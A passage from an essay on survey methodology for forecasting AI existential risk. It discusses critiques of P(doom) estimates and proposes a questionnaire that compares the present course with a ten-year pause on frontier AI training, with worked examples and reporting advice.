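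The 0.28% figure also assumes that a world without transformative AI has no existential risk. Growiec and Prettner say in a note that a small, constant background risk would not change their results qualitatively. That is true if the risk is the same in both worlds. But if it is 0.1% a year without transformative AI and well-behaved AI would remove it, repeating their calculation with only that change gives a highest acceptable risk of about 3.5%, up from 0.28%. A background risk of 1% a year gives about 25%.

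## Writing a risk question with a named comparison world

A survey can ask forecasters how dangerous the world would be after a decision to stop, so that modellers don't have to assume the answer. Some critics think the forecasts would be worthless no matter how well the questions were worded.

### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do with accident records. The second is to use a reliable model. For example, astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. The third is to rely on the forecaster's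 own judgement, which a good track record might support. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no such model, so forecasters have only their judgement to rely on.

A track record is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events, however. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and a second also knows it but never answers below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better logarithmic score. That figure assumes the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, they score the same wherever they agree, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. If every event has a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. But there have not been 1,000 global catastrophes to check forecasts against, and skill at predicting ordinary rare events may not carry over.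 Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say that the superforecasting programme was designed to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve quickly, not to assess extreme risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such numbers, because a government that limits people's freedom must be able to explain why.

One reply is that governments can't avoid the choice, since doing nothing is also an option, and rough, contested probabilities are all that anyone has. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which compares two worlds. Several readers asked how they could know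 this if the risk is so hard to estimate.

Any decision depends on some estimate, whether or not anyone writes it down, but this doesn't mean that a written estimate is accurate. A forecast that justifies spending more on research may still be too weak to justify a ban.

### Does AI have a baseline?

A reader of the essay objected that AI risk has no clear comparison world. An estimate of asteroid risk should leave out human action. If forecasters assumed that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk would be close to zero, and nobody would see a reason to prepare. The reader argued that climate policy also has a fairly clear baseline, because a company with no incentive to cut its emissions has no reason to care about them. But an AI forecast can't leave out human action, because without it there would be no AI. A world in which companies make AI more capable without making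 it more reliable is also unrealistic, because customers want products that do what they ask. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI risk.

The argument does count against one kind of estimate, the risk if nobody makes any effort at safety. Christiano had a similar doubt about his own 50% estimate for such a world. But a comparison world can include safety work. The person asking the question can choose a policy and describe it, and companies' ordinary safety work then continues in both worlds. The contrast with climate is also weaker than it looks, because even a climate baseline includes some mitigation, such as airlines buying efficient engines to save fuel.

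Choosing the comparison world makes the question's meaning clear, but people may still not know the answer. Nobody has observed a ten-year pause in AI, for example. An answer about one pause is also little help in estimating the risk under a shorter pause, or under one that China refuses to join.

Another reply is that the difference between two worlds may be easier to judge than the level of risk in either. Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, makes a related point using the example of two people who put AI risk at one in a million and at 10%. After an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day, the first might move to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. Hickman finds the changes informative because they show that the first person hadn't expected such an attack and the second had. She doesn't test whether people judge changes more accurately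 than levels.

Whether forecasters estimate the difference between two worlds more accurately than the risk in each world should depend on the kind of error they make. A forecaster who overstates the risk by 3 percentage points in both worlds still gets the difference right. One who doubles the risk in both worlds also doubles the difference, but gets its sign right. If the errors in the two worlds are unrelated and typically 3 points each, the difference is typically wrong by 4.2 points, which is more than the typical error in either risk estimate.

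Some uncertainties about a pause, such as how hard it is to align AI, affect both worlds. Others mainly affect one, such as whether a decade of inspections would damage relations between the US and China. The reply is therefore more convincing for a small policy change than for a ten-year pause.

### A complete set of questions

The questions below compare the present course with a ten-year international pause on frontier training (training the most powerful AI models). Forecasters first read the definitions of catastrophe, cause and dates, and answer question 1. They then read about the two worlds.

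| Term | Wording for forecasters |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe | One event, or a chain of connected events, kills more than 10% of the people alive at its start within five years. |
| AI-caused | The catastrophe would not have happened without AI systems built after 2022. A pandemic counts if terrorists needed AI's help to create the virus. A disaster that better AI would have prevented does not count. A war over AI policy counts only if AI systems helped to start it or made it this deadly. |
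| Dates | Count catastrophes that begin after 1 January 2030 and pass the 10% threshold by the end of 2050, or by the end of 2100. |
| Shared history | The two worlds are identical until 1 January 2030, with the same AI systems, governments and international relations. The decision tells you nothing new about how dangerous AI is or how well governments cooperate. |
| Present course | Governments do not adopt the pause described below. Governments and companies otherwise do whatever you expect, including safety work and regulation. |
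| Pause: scope | From 1 January 2030 to 31 December 2039, nobody may train a general-purpose AI model with more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run completed before 2030. The limit covers all stages of training and any further training of existing models. People may keep using existing models and studying their safety. |
| Pause: compliance | Every country with a data centre that could break the limit takes part and accepts inspections. Some developers cheat, but nobody completes a training run at more than twice the limit. |
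| After the pause | The limit ends on 31 December 2039 and training may resume. What people do with the ten years, and what they do afterwards, is part of your forecast. |

For questions 1 to 6, forecasters give the lowest plausible probability, then the highest plausible probability, then their best guess.

1. All things considered, how likely is an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100?
2. On the present course, how likely is a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, and by 2100?
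3. On the present course, how likely is an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, and by 2100?
4. With the pause, how likely is a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, and by 2100?
5. With the pause, how likely is an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, and by 2100?
6. How likely are governments to begin this pause on 1 January 2030 in reality? The present course gets the remaining probability.
7. Your best guesses imply that the present course is X percentage points more (or less) dangerous than the pause by 2100. Do you believe that? If not, change your answers. What are the lowest and highest plausible values of this difference?
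8. What are your main reasons for thinking that the two worlds differ, or that they don't?

The definition of catastrophe refers to a single event or chain of events because about 4% of the world's population dies of ordinary causes every five years. The computing limit is well below the 2030 frontier because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power.

The compliance rule stops forecasters from mixing their view of the pause with their view of how many countries would cheat. It also makes the pause look better than it would if some countries cheated. A government that doubts it could enforce the limit should ask questions 4 and 5 again, with a secret military project added to the description.

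All the questions give a year and ask for a probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* showed how much later people's forecasts are when they are asked this way than when they are given a probability and asked for a year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the wording affected answers to all its questions about dates. These findings are a good reason to use one form throughout, though the choice of 2050 and 2100 is a matter of judgement.

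### Two forecasters with the same P(doom)

Elena and Kofi are invented forecasters who both answer 10% to question 1. These are their best guesses for the other questions:

| | Elena, by 2050 | Elena, by 2100 | Kofi, by 2050 | Kofi, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present course, any cause | 7.5% | 14% | 7.5% | 14% |
| Present course, AI-caused | 6% | 10.5% | 6% | 10.5% |
| Pause, any cause | 3% | 10.5% | 6.5% | 16% |
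| Pause, AI-caused | 1% | 5.5% | 3% | 8% |
| Net change on the present course | +4.5 points | +3.5 points | +1 point | −2 points |

Elena gives the pause a 10% chance of happening and Kofi gives it 20%. Both sets of answers are consistent with a P(doom) of 10%:

Elena: (90% × 10.5%) + (10% × 5.5%) = 10%

Kofi: (80% × 10.5%) + (20% × 8%) = 10%

Elena thinks researchers would use the ten-year pause to make AI much safer, and that other dangers would grow only slightly. Kofi thinks researchers would learn little without newer systems to study. He also expects the pause to delay defences against pandemics and worsen relations between the great powers. Elena forecasts that by 2100 the pause would reduce AI-caused risk by 5 percentage points and increase background risk by 1.5 points. Kofi forecasts that it would reduce AI-caused risk by 2.5 points and increase background risk by 4.5 points.

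A survey that covered only the present course would show Elena and Kofi in complete agreement. One that covered outcomes only through 2050 would show that both think the pause is safer, because Kofi expects most of the pause's harm to come after that.

### The order of the questions, the answer format and the checks

Experts on health, food safety and conservation have written much guidance on eliciting probabilities, but experiments support only part of it. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found few recommendations common to all of them. These included using five to ten experts, testing the questions first, asking for reasons and combining answers only after everyone has responded. Question 8 follows this advice and partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that forecasters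 explain themselves.

The practice of asking for a range before a best guess comes from *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues. People who start with the extremes have to think of reasons the probability might be very low or very high, and they are less likely to cling to the first number that comes to mind. The word "plausible" discourages them from giving a useless range of 0% to 100%.

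In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, however, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) call the benefit for one-off events like these a "sensible but insufficiently tested intuition" and recommend using only the best guess in calculations. Question 7 asks for the range of the difference separately for a similar reason. Suppose Elena's plausible range for all-cause risk by 2100 is 5% to 30% on the present course and 4% to 25% with the pause. Subtracting opposite ends of these ranges gives a difference of −20 to +26 percentage points. But if her uncertainty is mostly about how hard alignment is, the two risks are high or low together, and she may be confident that the difference is positive.

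There is better evidence for having experts answer privately, discuss the results and then answer privately again. In one of Hemming and colleagues' examples, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. One expert's answer was so high that the group's mean was 10.16, although everyone else said 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

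But discussion may help less with questions about AI risk than with questions about starfish, which divers can count. It did little to bring forecasters of AI risk together in 2022 and 2023, so a survey team should expect it to reveal misread questions more often than to produce agreement. Hemming and colleagues also advise sharing background material only after the first round, since experts may stick too closely to any numbers in it. For this survey, those numbers would include published P(doom) figures.

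The order of the questions is based on judgement. Within each world, forecasters estimate the risk from all causes before the risk from AI, so that they are less likely to think only of AI when they estimate the total. Question 1 is about AI alone, but it comes first to record each forecaster's P(doom) before they read about the pause. Forecasters estimate the chance of the pause last, so that thinking about how unlikely it is doesn't distract them from imagining it. To test whether the order of the two worlds matters, a random half of the forecasters could answer questions 4 and 5 before 2 and 3.

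Each probability needs its own answer box. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), cancer specialists marked several probabilities on the same line and seemed to space the marks to look neat, though this was an observation from one project, not an experiment. The box should accept decimals, because a slider limited to whole numbers rules out answers between 0% and 1%. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* raises a similar concern about low answers on its own slider. The box should also show each answer as "1 in X", because the public's answers differed drastically between percentages and odds in the follow-up to the 2022 tournament. Showing both formats is a compromise that also needs testing.

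Some checks follow from the rules of probability alone. AI-caused risk can't exceed all-cause risk in the same world, and risk by 2050 can't exceed risk by 2100. Even people who work with forecasts can miss violations of these rules. Hickman's sceptic puts AI risk at one in a million, but gives the cyberattack a 1% chance and would put the risk at one in a thousand if the attack happened. The attack scenario alone then contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total.

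The answers to questions 3, 5 and 6 should also roughly reproduce the answer to question 1, as they do for Elena and Kofi. A gap can be legitimate, because a real pause might follow an alarming event, which questions 4 and 5 exclude. Survey teams should therefore ask forecasters about apparent errors instead of correcting them. Hemming and colleagues give the same advice about common slips such as entering 0.5 for 50%.

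Anyone who answers below 0.01% should also be asked how likely their reasoning is to be wrong and what the risk would be if it were. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a forecaster's argument gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the chance that the argument is wrong. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, no model can supply the numbers this question asks for, so they will be guesses, but leaving the question out amounts to assuming that the reasoning can't be wrong.

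### Reporting the results

The main result is each person's own net change, calculated before anyone combines the answers. Suppose 12 forecasters take part, including Elena and Kofi, and nine of them give all-cause risks by 2100 for both worlds. In percentage points, their differences are:

−4, −2, −0.5, 0, +0.5, +1, +3.5, +6, +20

A good summary would state that five of the nine respondents think the present course is more dangerous than the pause, three think it is less dangerous and one sees no difference. The median is +0.5 points, and the answers range from −4 to +20. The mean is +2.7, but without the highest answer it would be about +0.6. The summary should name the comparison world whenever it gives the difference, and the full report should list each respondent's answer and reasons under a code name.

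It should also disclose that three people left out at least one of the answers needed. The median for all 12 would be −0.25 if all three thought the pause much more dangerous, and +2.25 if they all thought the present course much more dangerous, so its sign depends on the missing answers. The three may have stopped because they couldn't imagine the paused world, which would be useful to know. Hemming and colleagues exclude people who drop out after the first round from the final average, which is reasonable as long as the report gives their number and their first-round answers.

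The differences should appear as numbers, with words added if they help. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in which readers' interpretations were closer to the intended probabilities when they saw numbers, alone or with words, than when they saw words alone. Numbers don't prevent every misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. That figure doesn't show whether she thought a pause would make the world safer.
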